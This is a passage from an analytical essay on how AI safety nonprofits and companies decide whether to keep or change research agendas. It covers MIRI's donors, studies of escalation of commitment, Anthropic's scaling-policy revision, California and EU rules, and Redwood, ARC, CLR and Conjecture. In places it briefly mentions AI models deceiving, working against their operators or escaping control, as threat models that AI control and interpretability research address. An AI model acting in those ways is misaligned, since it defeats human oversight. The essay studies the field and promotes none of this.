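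Critics see the persistence as a fault. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine, objected that MIRI's central story had stayed the same while AI moved from hand-written programs to systems trained on human text. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how people built the AI, and that trained systems are harder to control because nobody designs their inner workings. Which of them is right depends on whether learning from human writing makes an AI's aims more human. If it does, MIRI should have become less worried as the technology changed. If it doesn't, leaders starting again today could reasonably choose the same threat model, which would then pass the restart test.

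### Who paid for the new agenda

MIRI had enough money to change direction before it knew whether donors approved. After large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it ran no fundraiser until the end of 2025. From 2019 to 2024, its annual spending ranged from $5.4 million (in 2022) to $7.7 million (in 2020). At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, whose figures an AI model checked against the organization's tax filing, puts its 2024 spending at $6.5 million and its revenue at only $1.5 million.

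Savings of this size temporarily weaken donors' influence. They don't remove L, but they give an organization time to find new supporters before losing the old ones forces it to lay off staff. A nonprofit with three months of savings would have to persuade donors before changing its agenda.

MIRI's leaders wrote in late 2024 that they couldn't tell how many funders of their alignment research would support their communications and policy work. They thought fundraising might become easier because the case for the new strategy was simpler and less technical, but warned that they might have to scale back drastically.

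MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser had a target of $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and $1.6 million from matching funds. MIRI chose that target because it expected to have $10 million left after spending about $7.1 million that year, which was $6 million less than two years of its projected budget. Donors had given $514,853 by 25 December and gave another $1.29 million in the last week, including $582,427 on the final day. These gifts secured all the matching funds but left the fundraiser at 57 percent of its target. Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026.

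| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| 155 returning donors | about $1.1 million |
| 195 new donors | about $0.7 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | $1.6 million |
| Anonymous donor, early 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million |

These figures come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), which calls that fundraiser the strongest in MIRI's history, counting the match. MIRI would have had about 20 months of projected spending in reserve without the two later gifts, but with them it roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave about 61 percent of the money in the table, and the roughly 350 donors to the December fundraiser gave about 11 percent.

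MIRI's earlier income was concentrated too. Its *Top Contributors* lists supporters who have given at least $5,000 and agreed to be named. Their gifts, including matching funds they attracted, total roughly $40 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for about 40 percent of this, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for 14 percent.

The $10 million was not entirely new support either, because Moskovitz had already supported MIRI indirectly through Open Philanthropy, which has received most of its money from him and his wife, Cari Tuna. For MIRI, L depended mainly on what a few wealthy people thought of the new strategy.

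### How loyal the donors were

Returning donors gave 62 percent of the $1.8 million that individuals contributed to MIRI in December, so some past supporters accepted the new agenda. They gave about $7,200 each on average, twice the average for new donors. But MIRI has not said how many earlier donors decided not to give, so the share who stayed is unknown.

The 155 returning donors are about 3 percent of the 4,872 people and organizations that have ever given to MIRI. This share is a poor measure of loyalty, because many of the others gave small sums long ago and some may never have heard about the appeal. The 155 could also include people who first gave in 2023 or 2024, when MIRI was already changing. A better test would measure how many 2019 donors gave again and compare that with an AI safety nonprofit that had kept its agenda, since any charity can lose many of its donors in six years.

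Other things changed as well. MIRI suspected that falling cryptocurrency prices had reduced gifts from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. The match gave donors an extra reason to contribute, and the book had just brought MIRI more publicity than any research paper could. Compared with its 2015 drive, MIRI raised nearly three times as much from individuals but had only a third more donors, even though far more people had come to worry about AI over the decade.

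It is also unclear how much MIRI would have raised if it had continued with alignment research. If donors were already losing interest in agent foundations, as the new network's difficulties suggest, some would have left anyway. L should cover only the support that an organization loses because it changes its agenda, so leaders who count every departing donor will overestimate L.

There is little wider evidence on this question. Research that Kelly and Amburgey reviewed hints that changing backers is more dangerous for an organization than changing goals. MIRI's survival fits that pattern, since it changed its goals but kept at least some important backers. But one organization with large reserves can't establish that donors in general are so tolerant.

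### The argument over whether to give

Some potential donors openly questioned whether MIRI had earned their support. When MIRI published a post about its new strategy at the end of 2024, one reader complained that the post gave hardly any detail about the year's work and asked why donors should prefer MIRI to other groups. A member of MIRI's communications team replied that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and that donors could reasonably wait until the next appeal.

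The same complaint came up again in 2025, when one critic wanted several years of outputs and budgets, with an account of which projects had succeeded and how MIRI knew. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called agent foundations a clear success for its time and said the secret research was the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. But the employee also said that MIRI wanted to keep the freedom to try unusual projects without fully justifying each one, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

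Seeking donors who trust its judgment makes sense for an organization that expects to change its mind. Those donors will not feel misled when MIRI drops a project, but people who pay for agent foundations papers will. One critic also had a point, because trust in someone's judgment should depend on their record, and MIRI's record was hard to inspect while it kept its research secret. Another critic objected that the money could go to the world's poorest people or to other AI safety groups instead, and doubted that Yudkowsky understood modern AI well enough to deserve it.

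### When changing course gains support

Admitting failure can strengthen a reputation for honesty. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a group is candid about its results. Suppose also that a candid group would announce that its research had failed 80 percent of the time, and a less candid group 20 percent of the time. If the group announces a failure, she should raise her estimate that it is candid to 86 percent. She has also learned that it backed the wrong research, so whether she gives again depends on whether she cares more about its candor or its choice of research.

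The announcement is less informative if groups often abandon research because it has become unfashionable. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main research in 2020, before the public had shown much interest in the alternative, so it is hard to accuse them of doing so for money. Their turn to communications in 2023 is more ambiguous because it came as public concern about AI was rising quickly. Several readers praised MIRI's humility when it explained the new strategy, though praise is weaker evidence than a donation, and another reader accused it of having misrepresented its views before.

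An abandoned agenda can even lend authority to the new one. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with Soares in a Brazilian business magazine, presents his warning as weightier because he spent about a decade on the technical problem before giving up on it. He now wants the United States and China to monitor advanced AI chips as strictly as the materials for nuclear weapons. A campaigner who had never worked on alignment could not support the same proposal by saying they had first tried to solve the technical problem.

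New supporters can also replace old ones. More than half of MIRI's December donors were new, and together they gave about $685,000. If a pivot attracts more support than it loses, L becomes negative and the organization has a financial reason to change. That makes useful changes easier, but it could lead a nonprofit to choose whichever agenda donors find most exciting. Its leaders can guard against this by asking whether they would make the same change if the organization's income stayed the same.

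MIRI's new reputation may prove harder to shed than its old one. In 2026 MIRI has been publishing policy memos and a news service about AI, and giving away copies of the book. *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in October that Soares, in an interview, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50 percent. MIRI could probably return to technical research without losing all its supporters, because they would still recognize the danger it was addressing. If its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was much less dangerous than they had thought, they would have to take back their public statements and disappoint old and new donors at once. MIRI has not had to make a change that large since 2003, when it had far fewer supporters.

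## Leaders' public commitments

A founder who has told donors, recruits and reporters that one line of research will prevent a disaster must contradict herself to abandon that research. Yudkowsky and Soares would find this especially hard, because they put their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most leaders commit themselves less firmly, but even an essay or an interview can make them less likely to change agendas.

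Suppose the founder of the nonprofit worried about AI deception publishes an essay predicting that interpretability will reliably catch lying models within three years. Two years later, the evidence favors access restrictions. Switching would gain the equivalent of two researchers' work a year for four years, or 8 researcher-years, while the switching cost and the lost support would come to 5. She should switch, but the essay could stop her in two ways:

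- She reads the evidence too favorably because she wants the essay to be right. If she gives the case for switching only half its proper weight, the gain looks like 4, which is less than 5. The essay has lowered w.
- She reads the evidence correctly but expects donors to trust her less if she takes the essay back. If that would lose her another 4 researcher-years of support, the burden rises to 9, which is more than 8. The essay has raised L.

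A director may keep a nonprofit's founding agenda because they published an essay supporting it and want to defend that essay, or because they expect donors to punish the nonprofit for changing its agenda. Outsiders would see the same decision in both cases. A new director with no essay to defend might correct the first problem, but the second would remain if donors did punish the change.

### Staw's experiment

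Research on the first effect largely began with the psychologist Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two struggling divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and the share they gave to the division chosen earlier measured their commitment to it.

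Students gave the most money to a division when it was failing and they had chosen it themselves. Staw explained this as self-justification, because investing more let them keep believing that their first decision had been right.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have supported only part of this result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) closely followed the original procedure with 400 online participants. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars out of 20, that participants allocated to the division chosen earlier.

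| First choice and its result | Staw, 1976 | Replication, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own choice, declined | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| Participant's own choice, recovered | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Another officer's choice, declined | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Another officer's choice, recovered | 8.4 | 9.0 |

Participants in the replication again favored divisions they had chosen themselves, by 0.41 standard deviations, close to the 0.49 in the original study. But they gave less money to failing divisions than to successful ones, and there was no sign that being responsible for the choice mattered more after a failure. The results therefore support the idea that people are attached to their own choices, but not the idea that failure makes them invest more.

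Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. They left out the step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. If writing a justification helps to create the attachment, leaders who publish essays may be more affected than people who only make a choice. The Polish study also used a different language and different participants, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the justification mattered.

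Besides self-justification, initial preferences could also explain why people persist. People who choose a division presumably think it is the better one, while people who inherit someone else's choice may not. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists initial preferences as a separate influence on persistence, and notes that almost no experiments on responsibility have used real consequences. A founder who picked interpretability for good reasons may still find those reasons convincing. If they are still good, her agenda passes the restart test, however often she has defended it in public.

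Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined more than 160 studies. They found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent money and time, and that a threat to a decision-maker's ego is among the most powerful influences. Their analysis supports the broad claim that people stay too long with failing projects for several reasons. Because it predates the two replications, it can't restore confidence in the specific result they failed to find.

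Most of this research looks at a single decision, but a research leader can reconsider every few months. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that people who initially put more into a failing investment later withdrew, and that they put less into it when other investments were available. A leader who gets regular results and knows of other agendas might therefore change course late instead of never. But students in these experiments see clear losses, whereas a safety researcher whose method has failed can often say that it needs another year.

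### What a reversal does to a leader's reputation

Simonson and Staw (1992) distinguish the need to justify a decision to oneself from the need to justify it to others. They suggest that assuring people of confidentiality would reduce their need to justify a decision to others, because they could withdraw from it without exposing a mistake. A leader who has published an essay supporting a research agenda can no longer withdraw from it confidentially.

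Observers seem to penalize people who reverse themselves. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) told 429 people about a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence if he finished the product than if he stopped. Their ratings of his ability differed less.

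In a second experiment, 602 people could send some of their own money to a partner who had faced the same decision. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return part of it. People sent 60 percent of their money to partners who had finished the product, compared with 47 percent to those who had stopped. Their trust had some basis, since in a third experiment people who chose to finish planned to return slightly more than those who chose to stop, 35 percent compared with 31 percent.

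Participants in these experiments judged a single decision by a leader they didn't know. A donor who has followed a nonprofit for years knows much more about its leader and may see a reversal as a sign of honesty, as some of MIRI's readers did. Still, the experiments give founders a reason to expect some loss of trust even when a reversal is correct.

The third experiment also suggests that confidentiality may not solve the problem. Participants were about equally likely to finish the product whether or not their partner would learn of the decision. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have already absorbed how others would judge them. A founder might therefore hesitate to drop her agenda even in a private strategy meeting. The researchers would prefer organizations to make it respectable to change course, so that leaders earn trust by openly weighing costs and benefits at important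 points.

### When the leader leaves

If leaders protect their own past choices, organizations should find it easier to admit mistakes under someone new. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) tested this in *Escalation at the credit window*, using nine years of data from 132 California banks. Banks acknowledge bad loans by setting money aside for the losses or writing the loans off, and they did more of both after senior managers left. Bad loans did not predict which managers would leave.

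That second result makes it less likely that the banks were simply dismissing managers for bad lending, but some other problem could still have caused both the departures and the write-offs. Sarkar avoided most of this difficulty in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* by studying Indian banks whose chief executives had to retire at a fixed age. Their successors also set aside more for future losses, and they lent less.

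The successors may have had selfish reasons. A new chief executive who admits large losses in the first year can blame the previous one and look better later. Similarly, a new research director might abandon a sound agenda to have one of her own.

Organizations can also, without replacing anyone, ask someone other than the person who started a project to decide whether it continues. Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's work, lists a 2022 study of changing the person responsible and classifies its result as mixed.

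*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is closer to AI safety in subject, though it concerns fields rather than organizations. It compares the small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists worked before dying while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

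The eminent scientists had seldom held back rivals by directly controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them, and even afterwards avoided fields where the scientists' collaborators were closely connected or controlled important resources.

Neither study applies fully to a small nonprofit. A bank's new managers can see from payment records which loans have failed, but a new research director inherits a method whose value is still in dispute, and she probably owes her job to a board that shares the founder's view. In the study of scientists, the new ideas came from outsiders while the collaborators did less, which is a reason to doubt that the remaining staff will renew an organization. A founder's departure might therefore shrink her nonprofit but help the field.

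### Three commitments by AI companies

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people should understand very powerful AI systems before depending on them, and warned that such systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

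As of October 2026, that date has not passed, and the evidence since Amodei's essay is mixed. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed the kind of hidden problem he hoped to detect, but Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind became less hopeful about the field.

The target specifies a result but not a method, so Anthropic could abandon sparse autoencoders for simpler techniques and still meet it. It also doesn't define "reliably" or "most", or specify how to count the problems a method missed, so Anthropic could honestly call the target met when a critic would call it missed. In the essay, a leader tied his company's reputation to interpretability, but it isn't yet clear whether he would admit a failure.

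Ilya Sutskever has publicly softened his company's founding plan. After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build safe superintelligent AI as its first and only product. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, partly because superintelligence might take a long time and partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI and need to see it in use.

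He did not rule out the original plan, and a remark in an interview doesn't show that the company has changed course. Gradual release would also give the company something to sell, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in his thinking came from evidence. Still, he questioned the best-known part of his company's plan within 18 months of announcing it, which suggests that founders can retreat from what they have said in public.

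Anthropic went further and made a formal commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

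The policy helps determine which dangers Anthropic's safety teams test for, though it is not a research agenda. After the change, the company still worried about much the same dangers but was less confident that one company's restraint would prevent them, so its threat model had partly changed. The case suggests that public promises do not bind an organization strongly, at least when a competitor makes them hard to keep.

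### How a company's commitment gains legal force

Anthropic's policy is a safety framework, a document in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and states what it will do when they appear. Companies first adopted these frameworks voluntarily, and governments have since made some of their contents compulsory.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, the developer must publish the new version and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million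 for each violation.

The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight; or an AI system escaping its developer's or user's control.

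The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, agree to maintain a safety framework and to record how and why they change it. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers for breaches since August 2026.

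These rules preserve threat models more than research agendas. A company whose leaders stopped worrying about biological weapons would still need staff who could assess that risk. Neither set of rules requires a company to use interpretability or any other particular method, so a lab team could change its research completely and still test for the same dangers. The rules also don't protect work on dangers they don't list, such as people gradually handing over important decisions to AI, when a company cuts its budget.

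California's SB 53 may also bind developers less than it appears to. A developer can change its framework if it explains why, and it can decide how much to promise in the first place. Some companies will make fewer promises if they expect to have to justify every retreat. Companies can also put what the law requires in one document and their more ambitious promises in another that they can revise more freely. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The law still prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document.

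### When a commitment should hold

Leaders often make public commitments because they expect to be tempted later. A promise to pause, or to spend five years on difficult theory, matters only when the organization is tempted to break it. On this view, the embarrassment of a reversal is useful because it discourages the organization from dropping good work whenever donors lose interest.

This is true of some reversals. McNamara (2002) notes that putting more money into a troubled project can be rational if the expected return on that money is positive. One way to tell good persistence from bad is to check whether the reason for leaving is evidence about the danger or the method. If the nonprofit's donors become excited about another subject while its interpretability work is going as well as expected, the founder's essay helps preserve a sound agenda by making it awkward to follow them. But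 if a simple classifier detects lies better than the nonprofit's elaborate tools, and the founder cites her essay as a reason to continue, the essay helps keep a failed agenda going.

Another way to judge a leader's reason for dropping a promise is to check whether the leader foresaw it when making the promise. A version of Anthropic's policy from October 2024 already said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the government to act. Version 3.0 therefore widened an existing public exception, which makes competition look less like a convenient excuse for dropping the pledge, even though Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Whether the change was right depends on how much a pause by one company would reduce the danger, and Anthropic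 has a financial interest in the answer it reached.

Leaders can avoid some of these arguments by saying in advance what would change their minds. In her essay, the founder could have promised that, by the end of 2027, her detector would catch 80 percent of lies in models it had never seen and wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of honest answers. An outside group would run the test. If the detector failed, someone other than the founder would decide whether the agenda should continue, and the nonprofit would publish the reasons.

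A precise target makes both success and failure more informative. Suppose the founder thinks her agenda has a 60 percent chance of being sound, and that a sound agenda would meet the precise target 70 percent of the time and an unsound one 10 percent. Her confidence should rise to 91 percent if she meets the target and fall to 33 percent if she misses it. If she had promised only to "make major progress", she might be able to claim success 95 percent of the time with a sound agenda and 70 percent of the time with an unsound one. Claiming success should then raise her confidence only to 67 percent.

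An agenda that misses even the precise target still has a one in three chance of being sound, so a miss should start a review instead of automatically ending the research. Methods that improve slowly need later deadlines or intermediate targets. Staff will also have a reason to choose easy test models if their jobs depend on passing, much as a company that has promised to pause at a dangerous threshold has a reason not to find that it has crossed that threshold. An outside judge reduces this problem only if the organization can't switch to a more lenient one after seeing the results.

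## Which channels matter most in small nonprofits

An outside judge can change a small nonprofit's agenda only if the founder will listen. In a group of twelve, the founder has usually chosen the agenda, hired the staff and met every important donor, and hardly anyone can overrule her. The weight w that the nonprofit gives to new evidence is therefore close to the weight the founder gives it.

Small size also raises the switching cost S. Each resignation removes about 8 percent of the staff, and the organization seldom has a spare researcher to try a second agenda. A company can move an interpretability specialist to another department, but at a small nonprofit, anyone who can't or won't do the new work has to leave.

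The expected loss of support, L, depends on very few people. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy and standards, reported that it expected to cover its basic budget until the end of 2028, mainly with money from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both funders have also been important to MIRI.

When a small nonprofit changes its research agenda, its reserves determine whether it survives the months between losing old donors and finding new ones. The reserve it needs, in months of normal spending, is the share of income it loses multiplied by the number of months it takes to replace that income. Losing half its income for 18 months would use up nine months of reserves. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a nonprofit that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, aims to keep 12 months in reserve, enough to cover such a loss.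 A nonprofit with six months of reserves would run out of money after a year, even if the new agenda would have paid off in the third year.

### A worked example

Suppose the nonprofit worried about AI deception is deciding whether to switch from interpretability to access restrictions. The numbers here are invented. One unit is a month of one researcher's useful work, so twelve people produce 144 units a year. The new agenda would add 30 units a year (G) for four years (H). By switching, the nonprofit would lose 40 units of work (S) and outside support worth 30 units (L). The founder gives the evidence for the new agenda half the weight it deserves (w = 0.5).

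She compares 0.5 × 30 × 4 = 60 with 40 + 30 = 70, and the nonprofit stays. If she gave the evidence its full weight, she would compare 120 with 70, and the nonprofit would move. Because of her misjudgment, the nonprofit loses 50 units, or about four months of the whole team's work.

| Term | Present value | The nonprofit moves if the value is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.5 | above 0.58 | up 17% |
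| G | 30 a year | above 35 a year | up 17% |
| H | 4 years | above 4.7 years | up 17% |
| S | 40 | below 30 | down 25% |
| L | 30 | below 20 | down 33% |

Suppose S consists of 23 units for resignations, 9 for retraining and 8 for rebuilding tools, while L consists of 21 units for departing donors and 9 for grants cut short. If AI agents rebuilt all the tools at no cost, the total burden would fall from 70 to 62, and the nonprofit would still stay. It would also stay if retraining were free or if every funder let it change its grants, since either would lower the burden to 61. It would move if it persuaded all its staff to remain, which would lower the burden to 47, or if it kept every donor, which would lower it to 49. The result could differ for a nonprofit with other figures, such as one that gets most of its income from one long restricted grant.

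Even with better judgment, a founder should sometimes keep her current agenda. If she expects the new agenda to be useful for only two years, the full gain is 60, and she is right to stay. At full weight, the move is worthwhile only if she expects the new agenda to be useful for more than two years and four months.

### What changed and what stayed

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has changed its agenda several times since it began in 2021. Its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, describe the changes in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Redwood first tried to build a classifier that would reliably stop a language model from producing one kind of harmful text. In late 2021 it added interpretability as a second line of work, but grew pessimistic about it about a year later. In 2023 it turned to AI control, the study of how to prevent a disaster even if an AI model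 is working against the people who run it.

All three agendas address the danger that an AI system could escape human control. But Buck Shlegeris, who once thought AI takeover was by far the largest danger, now considers several others about as large, including a few people using AI to seize power. The concerns of Redwood's leaders have widened more than its research has. Redwood may have good reasons to leave those other dangers to other groups, since its staff have spent years thinking about AI models that turn against their developers.

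The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has changed less. In *Researcher (expression of interest)* (2025), ARC told applicants that its high-level agenda was still described by an early report on how to train AI systems to say honestly what they believe. ARC had mostly pursued one mathematical approach to this problem for the previous couple of years, so its method had developed while its goal stayed the same. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC as known for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

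CLR changed its leaders and narrowed its agenda in 2025. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over. Taylor left in August. CLR focused its experiments on the harmful characters, or personas, that language models can adopt after training. It focused its conceptual work on safe Pareto improvements, which are ways for AI systems to bargain that should leave no party worse off. CLR still existed to prevent enormous suffering, and it chose personas as a new topic partly because malicious ones seemed especially dangerous given that goal.

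Conjecture, founded in London in late 2021, is a company with about $10 million of venture capital, but it was similar in size to a small nonprofit. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous assessment from 2023, describes the company's move in late 2022 from interpretability and related work to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in humanlike ways. The critics thought poorly of Conjecture's research, so their account of the change is more useful than their judgment of the research.

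In all four cases, the organization's methods changed more than the danger it set out to address. This fits the idea that a founding threat model outlasts the agenda built on it. But four organizations are too few to establish a rule, and their concerns may have lasted because they are well founded.

### Who decided

At Redwood, a few conversations and some time alone mattered a great deal. Shlegeris remembers a week in December 2022 when an interpretability course had paused for a holiday. He walked around the empty classroom where he had been teaching and wondered whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. By then, he and Ryan Greenblatt had found ways to score published explanations of how models work, and the scores were unimpressive.

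Redwood's next agenda began when Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, asked what Redwood would do if it had to make AI systems safe right away. Greenblatt spent two weeks and then two months on the answer. Open Philanthropy was Redwood's main funder and had provided about $20 million of its roughly $21 million in publicly known grants by early 2023. Someone from that funder therefore helped start a change of agenda, although dependence on one funder is supposed to make a nonprofit cautious.

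The same concentration of authority had earlier led Redwood into interpretability. Shlegeris chose it partly because he thought it suited his ability to invent mathematical concepts. He now says this was the wrong skill to build on, and that Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all. This is unusually direct evidence for the restart test, since the person who chose the agenda says he would not choose it again. The success of the control research may have colored his memory.

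The history of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that an agenda can continue without its founder. ARC kept its original goal while Christiano was away, and it now lists him as executive director again. Its staff spend a significant part of their time discussing research priorities, and ARC encourages new members to join in. Staff could have chosen a different goal, but people who apply to ARC probably already find its goal attractive.

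CLR also kept its purpose under new leaders. If threat models survived mainly through a founder's personal commitment, CLR's should have weakened when its director left. At Conjecture, by contrast, much depended on one person, because a secrecy policy gave only the chief executive a full view of its projects. Staff who could see only part of the work would have found it hard to argue for a different direction.

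### What the changes cost

The clearest harm from changing agendas was the loss of staff. Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after its pivot, including Lee Sharkey, who had led its early work on sparse autoencoders. About ten people had left Redwood by early 2023, some through layoffs, though not all of these departures were due to changes of agenda. CLR lost staff in 2024 and 2025 and set aside much of its community building. Its staff departures came before or alongside its new focus, so they were not simply a result of it.

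Redwood also lost time on the classifier. Most of its technical staff worked on it for the first six months, and Shlegeris says the project had little influence. Redwood first described the results too favorably and later apologized. Shlegeris blames the overstatement partly on competition with Anthropic for recruits, which made him feel Redwood had to look strong. He now thinks Redwood should have begun with a roughly month-long project, so that a failure would have wasted little time.

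After the first control paper, Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing the organization and joining AI companies, where they expected to have more influence over how developers used their ideas. When staff asked about job security, the leaders could not honestly say their jobs were secure. The leaders decided to keep Redwood independent. A founder willing to close her nonprofit has little reason to protect its agenda, but her staff may look for other work.

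None of these accounts shows a donor leaving because of a pivot. CLR was seeking a fairly modest $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and maintain its reserves, and Conjecture's investors may have cared more about its products than its research methods. Donors could still have discouraged these organizations from attempting other changes.

### Change through new organizations

Even if most nonprofits keep their agendas, the field can change as new nonprofits appear. Hannan and Freeman, who developed the theory of structural inertia, thought existing organizations adapt so slowly that a population of organizations changes mainly as new ones enter and old ones close.

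The nonprofit METR is a good example because it began inside ARC. According to METR's early website, Beth Barnes ran it as a project on evaluating AI models, largely apart from ARC's other work. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised the project. According to METR's *Updates*, the project announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and it took its present name that December. Christiano later served on METR's board but no longer has any connection with it, according to METR's page *Paul Christiano*.

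The split let both agendas continue without retraining anyone. ARC could still appeal to people who wanted to do theory, while METR could build a reputation for measuring what AI models can do. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, while ARC had five full-time researchers. Evaluation might have attracted as much money at ARC, but the split let donors fund it without also having to believe in ARC's mathematical research.

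How quickly a field can change in this way depends on its growth. Suppose existing groups never change agenda or close, and all growth goes to new groups that choose the best agenda available. If the number of researchers grows by a fraction g each year, the share still working on old agendas after t years is

1 / (1 + g)^t

At 25 percent growth, half of all researchers would be working on newer agendas after about three years, compared with about 14 years at 5 percent growth. When funding stops growing, this kind of change requires old groups to shrink or close, which means donors must withdraw money from researchers they know.

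New organizations may resemble old ones more than the theory assumes. ARC shares an office with METR and Redwood. Shlegeris sits on ARC's three-person board, and Christiano advised Redwood on its early research. Founders from such a close circle will probably differ more in their methods than in their threat models. The theory also leaves out organizations that changed from within, as Redwood did more than once.

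The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* is a catalogue of research agendas with editions from 2023 to 2025. Its entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on the pragmatic kind of interpretability that Google DeepMind's team adopted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists among Google DeepMind's publications both the team's decision to give autoencoders a lower priority and its later argument for the pragmatic approach. A single edition can therefore show one agenda losing priority and another gaining it within the same team.

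To tell continued agendas from abandoned or relocated ones, someone would have to follow named researchers and their projects from one edition to the next. Comparing only the headings would be a poor way to count pivots. "Pragmatic interpretability" seems to be a new name for work that many of the same researchers had already begun, and a reader who found it only in the latest edition might wrongly conclude that new people had arrived. The entry's list of names is also a weak guide to who does the work, because it includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. It also includes Sharkey, which suggests that interpretability research continued elsewhere after Conjecture dropped it.

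### Whether small groups turn faster

A small nonprofit may be easy to redirect because its founder can explain a new plan to everyone in one meeting. Redwood's experience partly supports this. Two or three people completed its first control study in about four months. Soon afterwards, Greenblatt chose a different subject because it looked promising and easy, and he had most of the main results within about six weeks. Shlegeris points out that a manager who wanted everyone to pursue a single objective might have stopped him. ARC can also avoid long commitments to new people by inviting researchers for one to three months before deciding whether to hire them.

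Redwood spent about a year on interpretability before its leaders lost confidence in it. Recognizing the need to change direction took much longer than announcing the change. A follow-up to the first control study took 16 or 17 months, partly because few people were available to work on it. Small groups can decide quickly, but they often have nobody to test an alternative while the main project continues. Their decisions are also less predictable because one founder's stubbornness or open-mindedness can determine whether an agenda lasts for years or ends within a week.

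The available cases probably make pivots look more common than they are. A nonprofit that changes direction has to explain itself to donors and applicants, while one that never considers a change has nothing to announce. Suppose 10 of 40 small nonprofits pivot over five years, and outsiders hear about nine of those pivots but about the decision to stay at only three of the other 30 groups. They might conclude that three quarters of small nonprofits pivot, when only one quarter did.

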